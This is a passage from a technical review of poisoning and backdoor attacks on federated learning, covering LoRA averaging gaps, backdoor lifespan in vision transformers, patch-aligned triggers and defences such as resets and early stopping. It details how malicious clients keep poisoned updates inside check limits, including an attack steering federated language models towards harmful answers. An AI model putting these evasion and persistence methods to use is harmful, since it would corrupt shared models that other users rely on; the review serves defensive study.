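An untargeted attacker opposes the honest clients' updates. Suppose nine honest updates of length 1 point the same way and one malicious update of length 1 points the opposite way. The averaged update still moves the model by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the honest direction, so training slows a little but continues. A backdoor attacker can push in a direction that hardly matters for ordinary images. Honest updates contain little that would cancel this push, so even 0.1 per round can add up. Honest updates cancel more of it if the clients' own data contradict the backdoor, as would happen in the digit experiment if they held correctly labelled 7s from the writers the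 attacker had chosen. Honest training can also gradually remove a backdoor after the attackers leave, and how long this takes depends on the fine-tuning method.

Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are worse. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect, because the server does not know what to look for, whereas an untargeted attack lowers accuracy noticeably. *XFED* calls untargeted attacks the more severe threat because they can make the whole model useless. For a hospital network that tests each new version on its own images, the backdoor seems more dangerous, because the hospitals would notice a useless model and could go back to an earlier version.

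### Attackers that do not coordinate

Many untargeted attacks assume that malicious clients exchange information in every round. *XFED* tests whether this exchange is necessary, in a scenario where the same malware infects many devices and each device works alone. Each device computes an honest update and then adds a push in a direction that undoes learning. It keeps the push within the normal range using only how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds.

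Under FedAvg, there is little reason to expect coordination between attackers to help much. The server adds up the clients' updates, so malicious updates with the same aim reinforce one another whether or not the attackers communicate. Coordination could help more against defences that compare clients' updates, but the uncoordinated attack also did well against those.

When 20% of clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging, accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from 95.0% to 13.6%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 86.5% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing. The attack also seriously reduced accuracy under most of the defences. The most reliable defence was FLTrust, in which the server compares each update with one it computes from a small trusted data set. The attack reduced accuracy under FLTrust by 7.4 percentage points on MNIST and 8.8 on CIFAR-10.

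These results support the claim that attackers don't need to coordinate. *XFED* also rejects Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is robust enough in practice, but it does not show that an attacker could control 20% of a large phone network.

The experiments also provide little evidence about vision transformers. The models were fully connected networks with three or four layers, a convolutional network called AlexNet, and logistic regression. The paper concludes that the attack does not depend on the architecture, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, one clustering defence lost 42 percentage points with a fully connected network and 20 with AlexNet. Training also lasted at least 250 rounds, whereas a federation that fine-tunes a pretrained transformer for five rounds would give the attacker hardly any history from which to estimate a safe size.

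### Averaging the two LoRA matrices

LoRA complicates these calculations because a client uploads two matrices, A and B, while the model uses their product. Many systems average the two separately. With K equally weighted clients, the model then receives

$$\bar{A}\,\bar{B} = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} B_j\right) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_i B_j$$

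Averaging the clients' changes directly would give (1/K) Σ AᵢBᵢ, which contains only each client's own product. With ten clients, averaging the A and B matrices separately produces 100 products, 90 of which combine one client's A with another's B. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that no client could have trained such a combination. A malicious client's matrices appear in 19 of the 100 products, including two with each honest client's matrices.

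An example with single numbers instead of matrices shows the effect. Nine clients send A = 1 and B = 1, and one sends A = −1 and B = −1. Every client's product is 1, so the correct average is 1. But the A values average (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and so do the B values, so the model receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The tenth client could be honest. *FLAME* (2026), which studies language models, notes that two clients can represent the same change with completely different matrices. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the pair AR and R⁻¹B has the same product as A and B. In the example, R is −1. An honest client is unlikely to drift that far in one round, since all clients start from the same matrices.

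The difference between the correct average and the result of separate averaging has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_iB_i - \bar{A}\,\bar{B} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(A_i-\bar{A})(B_i-\bar{B})$$

In the example, the error is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The error is small when clients' values of A and B stay close to one another, and it tends to grow when uneven data or long local training drives them apart. It is zero if all clients share the same A or the same B.

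### What a server can miss

The client that sent (−1, −1) lowered the result by more than a third, but a server that checks only the products would find nothing wrong with its update. A client could also send A = 10 and B = 0.1, whose product is again 1. With nine honest clients at (1, 1), the average of A is 1.9 and the average of B is 0.91, so the model receives their product, 1.73.

Checking A and B only separately can also miss a malicious update. Suppose each matrix is a single number and honest clients send (2, 0.5), (0.5, 2) or (1, 1). A malicious client that sends (2, 2) stays within the honest range for both A and B, but its product is 4, while every honest client's product is 1. Clipping the changes to A and B does not solve this problem, because the effect of a change in one matrix depends on the size of the other. If A is 10, raising B by 1 raises the product by 10.

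In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) exploit this second gap with an attack they call gradient assembly poisoning. They tested it on five language models, with A and B averaged separately across ten clients, two of them malicious. The malicious clients kept each matrix within the normal range while steering the combined model towards harmful answers over many rounds. A check on the size of the matrices caught none of the malicious uploads, and a check for suspiciously similar clients caught 1.2%.

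The damage varied widely between models. For ChatGLM-6B, a score for overlap with reference answers fell from 0.76 to 0.57, but for the largest model, LLaMA-33B, it stayed at 0.81. The figures for LLaMA-13B conflict. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 0.83 to 0.71, while its table of results shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83.

It is also unclear how much the attack depends on servers not checking the product AB. The attackers steer the average A and the average B towards targets prepared in advance, in steps small enough to pass the checks. A slow attack on ordinary weights could work in much the same way. Dong and colleagues suggest that servers should also check AB, but they give no results for this.

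There seem to be no published tests of this attack on a vision transformer. The algebra is the same for any model whose LoRA matrices are averaged separately, so the gap also exists in vision transformers trained this way, but the language-model results do not show how much the attack would harm an image classifier.

Dong and colleagues warn that checking products would reduce LoRA's efficiency, but a check on size should add little computation. The squared length of AB equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of AᵀA and BBᵀ, which are both r × r matrices. With rank 2, the server can compute this from 2 × 2 matrices without building the full 768 × 768 product. It would still have to check A and B separately to catch uploads such as (10, 0.1).

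### Averaging schemes without the mismatch

Several schemes avoid or reduce the error from separate averaging. Ramesh and Dass (2026) compare the main ones in *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA*, a study of accuracy in vision transformers.

The simplest fix is to freeze A at its random starting value and train only B. Since A is then the same for every client, averaging B gives exactly the average of the products BA. Updates are also easier to check, because a client can no longer hide anything in the combination of two matrices. However, freezing A halves the number of LoRA parameters that clients can train. In *LoRA-FAIR* (2024), an early comparison on vision transformers, this method had the lowest accuracy.

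Another exact method is stacking. The server places all the clients' A matrices side by side and all their weighted B matrices on top of one another, so that multiplying the two stacks gives the sum of the clients' own products. Ten rank-2 updates become one rank-20 update, and every client must download matrices ten times as large. Clients then add the product to their copy of the backbone and start again with fresh LoRA matrices. Removing the mismatch does not guarantee better accuracy. In the *LoRA-FAIR* comparison, stacking did no better than separate averaging on one of the two image collections, which *LoRA-FAIR* attributes to clients restarting with fresh matrices.

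The server can also compute the correct average and then compress it. A singular value decomposition splits the averaged matrix into components ordered by strength, and the server keeps only the strongest. Ramesh and Dass do this without building the full matrix and choose the cut-off automatically for each layer. They treat the strong components as what the clients agree on and the weak ones as noise from uneven data. This might remove a weak malicious change, but it would keep a strong one because the method sorts components by strength alone.

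Other schemes stay closer to separate averaging. In *LoRA-FAIR*, the server adds a correction to the averaged B, which brings the product closer to the correct average. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) rotates each client's matrices into alignment before averaging. In the single-number example, this would turn (−1, −1) into (1, 1) and remove the error, but in general some error remains. For language models, *CFLoRA* (2026) makes separate averaging exact by giving all clients a shared mask that selects complementary parts of the two matrices.

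The choice also affects privacy. Stacking requires the server to see every client's matrices, so it does not work with secure aggregation. Clients could instead upload their full products for the protocol to add up, but at rank 2 each client would then send 589,824 numbers per adapted matrix rather than 3,072. With a frozen A, the server needs only the sum of the B matrices, so secure aggregation works without extra upload. Enforcing a clipping limit would then require proofs of each update's size, such as Armadillo's.

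## Backdoors under full and low-rank fine-tuning

A malicious client can plant a backdoor through ordinary training. It adds a trigger to some of its images, relabels them as its chosen class, and trains on them together with its normal images. The resulting update improves the model on the real task and also links the trigger to the chosen class. Averaging weakens this link, but honest updates do little to cancel it, so the effect of repeated malicious uploads accumulates.

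Once the malicious clients leave, the backdoor usually fades. Honest clients never train on the trigger, so they overwrite the backdoor only by accident. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains the fading using the example of a single weight. Suppose the backdoor works only while this weight is higher than it was before the attack. If the real task also depends on the weight, any honest update may lower it again, so the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round.

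The same paper introduced backdoor lifespan, the number of rounds after the attackers leave in which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, normally 50%. Lifespan depends heavily on the attack window, the rounds in which the malicious clients take part, because a longer window lets them establish the backdoor more firmly.

### Three attacks designed to last

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. The attacker later shows the finished model the whole trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested this with a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. After 50 rounds, the attack success rate was still 89%, compared with 21% for a single attacker who used the whole trigger.

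That comparison also gave DBA four malicious clients instead of one. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers in 875 training runs with convolutional and fully connected networks. Adding attackers that all used the whole trigger raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. The gains from splitting were mostly due to placing the pieces in the four corners of the image, whereas DBA places them close together. Lian and colleagues conclude that DBA's reported advantage comes mainly from having more attackers, and their evidence seems strong.

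Neurotoxin is designed to keep backdoors from being accidentally overwritten. The attacker identifies the parameters of the shared model that changed most in the previous round and leaves them out of its own update. In most of the original tests, on language models and small convolutional networks, this made backdoors last two to five times as long. For one single-word trigger, the lifespan rose from 32 to 122 rounds. Poisoned images alone are not enough for this attack because the attacker has to modify the training software.

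A3FL (Zhang, Jia et al., 2023) changes the trigger during the attack. The malicious client trains a copy of the shared model to ignore the trigger, then adjusts the trigger's pixels until they fool both the current model and the copy. This is meant to produce a trigger that would survive even if the server knew about it and tried to remove it. On a convolutional network, with five malicious clients out of 100 and a 100-round attack window, the success rate was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack.

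*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) retested all three attacks on convolutional networks. With clients drawn at random, DBA did worse than an undivided trigger with the same number of pixels (38% success against 58% on CIFAR-10). Neurotoxin worked less well when the malicious clients held different images, because each then avoided different parameters. A3FL's published code contained an error, and correcting it made the attack significantly weaker. A3FL still reached 97% success on CIFAR-10, but it did slightly worse than a fixed trigger on handwritten characters.

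An optimized trigger may last partly because it exploits features the model already has, which leaves honest training less to overwrite. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could reach a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning.

### The lifespan experiment

Vuillod and colleagues appear to have been the first to test these attacks on a federated model fine-tuned with LoRA. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet to classify EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA of rank 2, 8 and 32 on the query and value matrices. As in the earlier calculations, five of the 100 clients were malicious and updates were clipped. Training ran for 1,500 rounds, far longer than the task required, to give the backdoors time to fade.

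The baseline attack used a fixed trigger, a red 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of the image. Clean accuracy was about 97% for every fine-tuning method, with or without an attack, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

The main comparison is between attack windows of 30 and 200 rounds. They allowed about 15 and 100 malicious uploads respectively.

With the 30-round window, lower ranks made the backdoor weaker. At the end of the window, the baseline attack succeeded on 92% of triggered images at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2. These modest differences had a large effect once the malicious clients had left. A3FL's success rate stayed above 60% until round 400 at rank 32, but only until round 90 at rank 8. From this experiment alone, one would conclude that a low rank protects the model.

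With the 200-round window, the order was reversed. The 60% lifespan of the baseline attack was 330 rounds for full fine-tuning, 767 for rank 32 and 960 for rank 8. At rank 2, the success rate was still above 60% when training ended at round 1,500. Vuillod and colleagues define lifespan as the last round in which the success rate is above the threshold, so these numbers include the attack window. After the malicious clients left, the backdoor lasted another 130 rounds for full fine-tuning, 567 for rank 32, 760 for rank 8 and more than 1,300 for rank 2.

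### Why the order reverses

The attack success rate is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor lasts after the attack stops. In Vuillod and colleagues' experiments with full fine-tuning, attacks stopped after 40, 70 or 100 rounds had reached success rates of 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%. The backdoor from the 100-round attack lasted more than three times as long as the one from the 40-round attack, although its success rate was only 6.3 percentage points higher. This is likely because training keeps strengthening the link between trigger and label even after the model misclassifies nearly all triggered images, which leaves more for honest training to undo.

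A simple model shows how a low rank can help in one experiment and hurt in the other. Let s be the strength of the backdoor when the attackers leave, measured so that the success rate falls below 60% when s drops below 1. If honest training removes a fraction b of the remaining strength in each round, and b is small, the backdoor lasts for about

$$L = \frac{\ln s}{b}$$

further rounds. Suppose a low rank slows down both learning and forgetting. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

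| | Forgetting per round, b | Strength after short window | Further rounds | Strength after long window | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 115 |
| Low rank | 0.002 | 1.1 | 48 | 10 | 1,151 |

After the short window, the low-rank backdoor is barely above the threshold and soon drops below it. The two backdoors are equally strong after the long window, so how long each one lasts depends only on the speed of forgetting.

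Vuillod and colleagues propose essentially this explanation. They argue that LoRA slows the whole federated process, so honest clients take longer to overwrite the backdoor. As evidence, they measured how much the parameters changed every 50 rounds. After round 500, the standard deviation of these changes was about 50 times smaller at rank 2 than with full fine-tuning, and about 10 times smaller at rank 32.

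It is unclear how much can be concluded from these ratios, because Vuillod and colleagues do not state whether the calculation includes the frozen weights. If it does, the frozen weights alone would make the standard deviation about 32 times smaller at rank 2 and nine times smaller at rank 32, even if every trained parameter moved as much as under full fine-tuning. Most of the reported difference could then come from counting weights that cannot move. Whether the backdoor is overwritten depends on how far the trained parameters move, since those parameters hold it.

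A second piece of evidence, a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representations of the test images, avoids this problem. At round 200, most triggered images formed a cluster close to the attacker's chosen class under both full fine-tuning and rank 2. A thousand rounds later, the cluster remained at rank 2, but under full fine-tuning the triggered images had returned to their true classes. The rest of the map had also changed much more under full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that the low-rank model changes less, but does not explain why.

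The effect may not be specific to LoRA. Dao and colleagues tested a convolutional network in a setup where the server could multiply each averaged update by a factor before applying it. With a small factor, the model learned the backdoor more slowly but also retained it longer. Other ways of slowing training might therefore involve the same trade-off.

The result is somewhat surprising given the reasoning behind Neurotoxin. A rank-2 model has so few trained parameters that the backdoor and the real task must share many of them, which should make honest clients more likely to overwrite the backdoor by accident. One possible explanation is that honest clients have little left to learn once accuracy reaches 97%, so their updates barely change the shared parameters. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

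### How general the result is

The study's appendix has further results for the baseline attack with a 200-round window. The table gives the last round in which the success rate was above 60%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Data and attackers | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, 5 malicious clients | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| EuroSAT, 5, half their images poisoned | 367 | 756 | 886 | 1,166 |
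| EuroSAT, 5, all their images poisoned | 374 | 751 | 909 | over 1,500 |
| EuroSAT, 10 malicious clients | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |
| EuroSAT, 2 malicious clients | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| GTSRB, 5 malicious clients | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 malicious clients | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |

In every row, the backdoor lasted longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it lasted at least as long at lower ranks as at higher ones. But the size of the effect varies a great deal.

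With two malicious clients, the three ranks differ by only 12 rounds. The explanation above can account for this, because at rank 2 the two clients needed 186 rounds of the 200-round window to reach a 95% success rate. That left only 14 rounds to strengthen the backdoor further, so even a window of this length can be too short if there are few attackers.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain. Ranks 32 and 8 have almost the same lifespan, and even at rank 2 the backdoor lasted only 30 rounds after the attack. For full fine-tuning, the 90-round lifespan ended while the malicious clients were still active, although the attack had reached 95% by round 30. Either the backdoor failed during the attack, or the CIFAR-10 lifespans are counted from a different starting point. Vuillod and colleagues describe the results as the same as on EuroSAT, but the lifespans differ even though the order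 is the same.

Individual lifespans at rank 2 also look noisy. Doubling the number of malicious clients from five to ten should not make the backdoor fade sooner, but the lifespan fell from over 1,500 rounds to 1,254. The tables don't show the spread between repeated runs, so a difference of a few hundred rounds may not be meaningful.

Rank had the same effect on the Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to small windows of the image, as on ViT-B/16. In another experiment, the researchers applied LoRA to the two-layer network (MLP) in each block as well as to the query and value matrices, which trains several times as many parameters. Backdoors then had shorter and less stable lifespans, closer to those under full fine-tuning, but still lasted longer at lower ranks. Both results fit the view that lifespan depends on how much of the model clients can change.

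As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the lifespan experiment on vision transformers. The nearest evidence comes from language models, and it supports the two halves of the result separately.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the same number of poisoned examples produced a backdoor success rate of 52% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 16. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that in federated language models with a dishonest server, backdoors were harder to plant at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full fine-tuning, though these ranks are far higher than those used for ViT-B/16. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested ranks from 4 to 512 and also found that backdoors tended to be harder to plant at lower ranks, but that low ranks were more vulnerable to untargeted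 poisoning. A federation that lowers the rank to hinder backdoors might therefore make untargeted poisoning easier.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examined language models that already contained a backdoor. After LLaMA was fine-tuned, the attack success rate was 5.6 percentage points above clean accuracy with LoRA and 57 points below it with full fine-tuning. This supports the lifespan result only indirectly, because the backdoor was in the pretrained weights, which LoRA leaves frozen. In the experiment on vision transformers, the malicious clients planted a backdoor in the LoRA matrices, where honest clients could have overwritten it.

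The finding that a low rank slows the planting of a backdoor seems fairly well supported. It is plausible that a low rank also makes an established backdoor last longer in vision transformers, but the evidence for this comes from one research group, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### The attack window also changes which attack looks worst

With full fine-tuning and a 30-round window, A3FL had the longest lifespan of the four attacks, while DBA and Neurotoxin slightly outperformed the baseline after round 100. With a 200-round window, the ranking changed, and DBA did particularly well. Each malicious client in DBA trains on only a quarter of the trigger, so the attack benefits from extra time. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that A3FL's long lifespan in short experiments comes from its speed rather than any special persistence.

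At rank 2, the order of the attacks changed again. With 200 rounds, the DBA and Neurotoxin backdoors faded sooner than the baseline's. Vuillod and colleagues write that they also took longer to plant, but in their table all three attacks reach 95% within two rounds of one another. Neurotoxin may have done poorly because a rank-2 model has few parameters that training on the real task leaves unchanged.

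These comparisons are fairer to the baseline than the original DBA experiment, because every attack had five malicious clients. The attackers also placed the pieces of DBA's trigger next to one another, a layout that Lian and colleagues found had no consistent benefit on other networks.

The results on convolutional networks do not necessarily conflict with this. With ten clients drawn per round, the 100-round window in the A3FL paper allowed about 50 malicious uploads. That may have been enough for A3FL but not for slower attacks. *SPA* (2025) also used a 100-round window, with three malicious clients. Its own attack stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards, A3FL lasted about as long, and the other attacks faded quickly. Without longer windows, it is impossible to tell how much of A3FL's advantage in these studies comes from speed.

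A3FL also took more than 20 times as long to run as each of the other attacks in the tests on ViT-B/16. A server that sets a deadline for uploads might therefore exclude a malicious phone, but probably not a malicious hospital with a powerful computer.

### Stopping early

The model learned the real task much sooner than the backdoor. The table gives the number of rounds until clean accuracy and attack success rate each reached 95% on EuroSAT.

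| | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, during baseline attack | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Success rate, baseline attack | 29 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Success rate, DBA | 33 | 35 | 31 | 51 |
| Success rate, Neurotoxin | 30 | 31 | 34 | 52 |
| Success rate, A3FL | 26 | 18 | 26 | 28 |

With the baseline attack, the backdoor took 3.6 to 5 times as many rounds as the real task. A3FL narrowed this gap at rank 2, where the backdoor took 28 rounds and the real task took 13.

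The baseline attack's success rate did not begin to rise until about round 15, even though malicious clients could take part from the start. At rank 2, most of the increase came between rounds 15 and 50. Vuillod and colleagues connect this with earlier work on language models by Zhu and colleagues, who described two stages of training on poisoned data. The model first learns mainly features useful for the real task, then learns the backdoor.

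This suggests that stopping training as soon as the model is accurate enough is a simple defence for short projects. A federation that stopped at round 12 with rank 2 would have had a model with 95% accuracy, about two percentage points lower than with longer training, and practically no backdoor from the baseline attack. Stopping early is also compatible with secure aggregation, because it does not require the server to inspect individual updates.

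The margin could be much smaller in a federation of a few institutions. By the earlier arithmetic for clipped updates, one malicious hospital out of four could match the total push behind a 95% backdoor success rate in about six rounds with full fine-tuning and 11 at rank 2. That is roughly when clean accuracy reached 95% in the experiment. The estimate is rough because it ignores the model's tendency to learn the real task first, but it suggests that hospitals should not assume they have 15 safe rounds.

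Early stopping also offers no protection if the attackers arrive after the model has become accurate. This matters for federations that keep learning from new data, such as those that train phone keyboards or predict machine failures. Each time training restarts, attackers get another opportunity, and remnants of an old backdoor may still be in the model. Vuillod and colleagues raise the question of repeated attack windows but do not test them.

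### Resetting part of the LoRA matrices

For federations that have to continue training, Vuillod and colleagues propose speeding up forgetting by resetting 1% of the parameters in A and B to their starting values every five rounds. Clients then retrain those parameters. Each reset affects a different 1%, so it takes 500 rounds to go through both matrices once.

This study initialized A and B with PiSSA, which splits each pretrained matrix in two. The strongest components become the initial A and B, and the remainder stays frozen. Resetting a parameter to its initial value therefore restores part of the original pretrained model. Repeating the main experiments with standard LoRA initialization, which starts B at zero, led to the same conclusions about rank.

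The reset works because honest clients have plenty of images to restore the lost accuracy, while nobody has triggered images to restore the backdoor after the attack. At rank 2, after a 200-round window, the baseline backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds with resets but survived to the end of training without them. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.5 percentage points. DBA, Neurotoxin and A3FL backdoors also faded faster with resets.

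On this evidence, Vuillod and colleagues recommend combining a low rank with resets, so that the model learns the backdoor slowly and forgets it quickly. This seems sensible for long-running federations, especially as the server could reset the shared matrices without seeing any individual update. However, the method does not stop attackers from planting a backdoor, and the model remains dangerous for the few hundred rounds that forgetting takes. Malicious clients that stay in the federation can also retrain the reset parameters. Vuillod and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who adapt to the resets, for example by planting the backdoor in the classification head, which the resets leave unchanged.

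## Triggers shaped to image patches and attention

Most of the attacks in the lifespan experiment came from work on convolutional networks. An attacker who knows that the shared model is a vision transformer can instead fit the trigger to the patches the model divides images into. In measurements, simple triggers work only slightly better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and some kinds of trigger work worse, though several papers argue that fitting triggers to patches makes transformers especially easy to backdoor.

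### How a trigger becomes a token

Write E for the patch embedding, xᵢ for the pixels of patch i and pᵢ for its positional embedding. The patch enters the network as the token Exᵢ + pᵢ. If an attacker pastes a pattern t over the whole patch, the token becomes Et + pᵢ, which is the same for every image. If the attacker adds the pattern faintly to the pixels instead, the token becomes

$$E(x_i + t) + p_i = (E x_i + p_i) + E t$$

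The trigger then contributes the same vector, Et, regardless of the image's content or which patch the trigger is in. Shifting the pattern by half a patch both horizontally and vertically spreads it over four tokens, each of which is still three-quarters ordinary image. A trigger aligned with the patch grid therefore gives the model a more consistent signal to learn from.

Self-attention lets every other token draw on the trigger's token in the first block. If the class token's attention scores are equal for all 197 tokens, each token gets about 0.5% of the attention. Raising only the trigger's score by 6 increases its share to 67%, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Separate pieces of a trigger can also influence the same token at once, however far apart they are.

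The split triggers of DBA worked on small convolutional networks, so a model can combine separate pieces of a trigger without attention. A convolutional filter typically covers only a few pixels, but real networks shrink the image as they process it, so distant marks can affect the same point after far fewer layers. Without shrinking, a network with 3-by-3 filters would need about 100 layers to combine two marks 200 pixels apart.

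Even a transformer may not combine the pieces of a trigger immediately. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) defined a "backdoor direction" as the average difference between a model's internal activations on triggered and clean images. For fixed triggers, adding this direction to all tokens of a clean image activated the backdoor from the earliest blocks. Adding it only to the class token had almost no effect until later blocks, where the effect rose sharply within two or three blocks. Removing a single direction from the weights lowered the average attack success rate across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Calculating the direction requires knowing the trigger, so the method explains backdoors but is not a practical defence.

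### Comparisons with convolutional networks

The best-known early study is BadViT, presented by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues in *You Are Catching My Attention* at CVPR 2023. It used centralized training. Before designing their own trigger, they fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers (DeiT) and two convolutional networks (ResNet) on ImageNet with two simple triggers. One was a white square the size of a patch, either aligned with the patch grid or shifted half a patch off it. The other was a faint picture blended into the whole image. The table gives the attack success rates and the strength of the blended picture during training.

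| Model | Square on the grid | Square shifted half a patch | Blended, 2% | Blended, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.3% | 91.1% | 21.2% | 91.5% |
| DeiT-S | 96.3% | 94.0% | 21.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.5% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 99.9% |

Aligning the trigger with the grid raised the success rate by 5.2 and 2.3 percentage points on the transformers and slightly lowered it on the convolutional networks. This suggests that alignment matters, but the effect is small, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs. The blended triggers provide contrary evidence, since the faintest one largely failed on the transformers.

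An earlier comparison also found little difference between architectures. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on three data sets. A small patch trigger succeeded on 96.5% to 98.5% of images with ViT and on 94.8% to 97.1% with BiT, a large convolutional network. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image worked almost perfectly on both.

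*Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?* goes further, ranking ViT as the least robust architecture it tested and ResMLP as the most. ResMLP also cuts images into patches, but it mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. If the ranking holds generally, the use of patches alone cannot explain ViT's weakness.

Yuan and colleagues then optimized the pixels of the square to draw as much attention as possible in every layer. This trigger reached 100% success on all six transformers tested. It still reached 95% when only 0.2% of the training images carried it, whereas the white square failed completely at 1%. It also reached 99.9% at 4 by 4 pixels, a sixteenth of a patch. Drawing attention therefore seems to matter much more than filling the patch.

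In federated fine-tuning, an attacker could prepare such a trigger on a public backbone before joining. LoRA on the query and value matrices would also leave the attacker considerable freedom. It keeps the patch embedding and key matrices frozen, but training can still change the queries, and so how strongly other tokens attend to the trigger.

### Triggers that work in other patches

If a trigger adds the same vector to any token, it might work in patches where the attacker never trained it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PASTA* with a pretrained ViT. They trained the model with a faint trigger in the centre of the image, then moved the trigger to each of the 196 patches in turn. The average success rate was 79.8%, or 99.3% for a trigger that replaced the patch entirely. On a small convolutional network, moving the trigger by a few pixels reduced success to about 10%, the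 level of random guessing.

This comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues moved the trigger by whole patches on the transformer but pixel by pixel on the small convolutional network, and used different data sets and triggers for the two. A convolutional filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears, so the convolutional network's sensitivity to position may come from the fully connected layers at its end. However, they report that moving the trigger had only a weak effect on more advanced convolutional networks.

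Not every trigger worked across patch positions on transformers, either. In the main comparison on ImageNet, a plain patch trigger succeeded on 99.9% of images in its original position but on an average of only 1.2% across all patch positions.

*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) had earlier tested separated trigger pieces in an attack that alters a few bits of a finished model in memory. A trigger in a single area reached 89.6% at one position and 94.7% at another, while one split across several patches reached 99.9%. They didn't run the same comparison on a convolutional network, so the advantage may not be specific to transformers.

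### The Multi-Patch Grid Attack

*Multi-Patch Grid Attack*, an April 2026 preprint by Sudheer, Deepak and colleagues, makes the most direct claim about federated vision transformers. It uses 3,064 brain MRI scans showing three types of tumour, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and divided unevenly among ten clients. Two malicious clients add a trigger to 15% of their scans and label those scans as glioma. The trigger is a thin cross through the centre plus marks that fill the four corner patches.

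After 40 rounds with plain averaging, the attack success rate was 94.13% and clean accuracy was 86.13%, almost the same as the 86.30% without an attack. On a second MRI collection, the attack success rate was 95.0% and clean accuracy was 89.3%. With only one malicious client, the attack success rate fell to 53%.

Sudheer and colleagues tested the backdoor's persistence in a separate run where the malicious clients left after round 25. Over the next 15 rounds, with only honest clients, the attack success rate fell from 95.5% to 87.0%. They conclude that one-time participation is enough to plant a durable backdoor, but the malicious clients had taken part for 25 rounds. Fifteen rounds is also too short to compare with the backdoor lifespans of hundreds of rounds on ViT-B/16.

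The model was a small custom transformer with about 850,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as ViT-B/16 has. The preprint mentions no pretraining, so Sudheer and colleagues apparently trained it from scratch. Its slow learning is consistent with this. Even without an attack, it took 32 rounds to reach 85% accuracy, while the pretrained ViT-B/16 in the satellite-image experiment reached 95% in about seven.

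The backdoor also developed before the real task here. It passed 90% success in round 13, while clean accuracy did not reach 85% until round 35, so stopping early would not have helped this federation. In the satellite experiment, the model learned the real task first, possibly because it was pretrained or because malicious clients made up a much smaller share of each round.

### Whether alignment with the grid is the cause

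Sudheer and colleagues call alignment with patch boundaries "the key differentiator" between their attack and earlier ones, but their preprint reports neither of two controls that would test this. One would shift the same trigger off the grid, so that each corner mark covers parts of several patches. The other would apply the same trigger to a convolutional network trained on the same scans. If alignment is the cause, the shift should weaken the attack on the transformer but not on the convolutional network.

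Its own breakdown of the trigger counts against the claim. The corner marks alone, which fill their patches exactly, reached 91.5% success, while the cross alone, which fills no patch and changes half as many pixels, reached 94.0%. Using both reached 100%. This suggests that combining the marks works better than using either set alone, but gives no sign that aligning marks with patches helps.

One result does fit the claim. Randomly cropping and resizing the scans reduced the attack's success rate from 97.0% to 52.5%. Sudheer and colleagues attribute the drop to the corner marks moving off their patches, but it could also have happened because cropping cuts away part of any mark in a corner.

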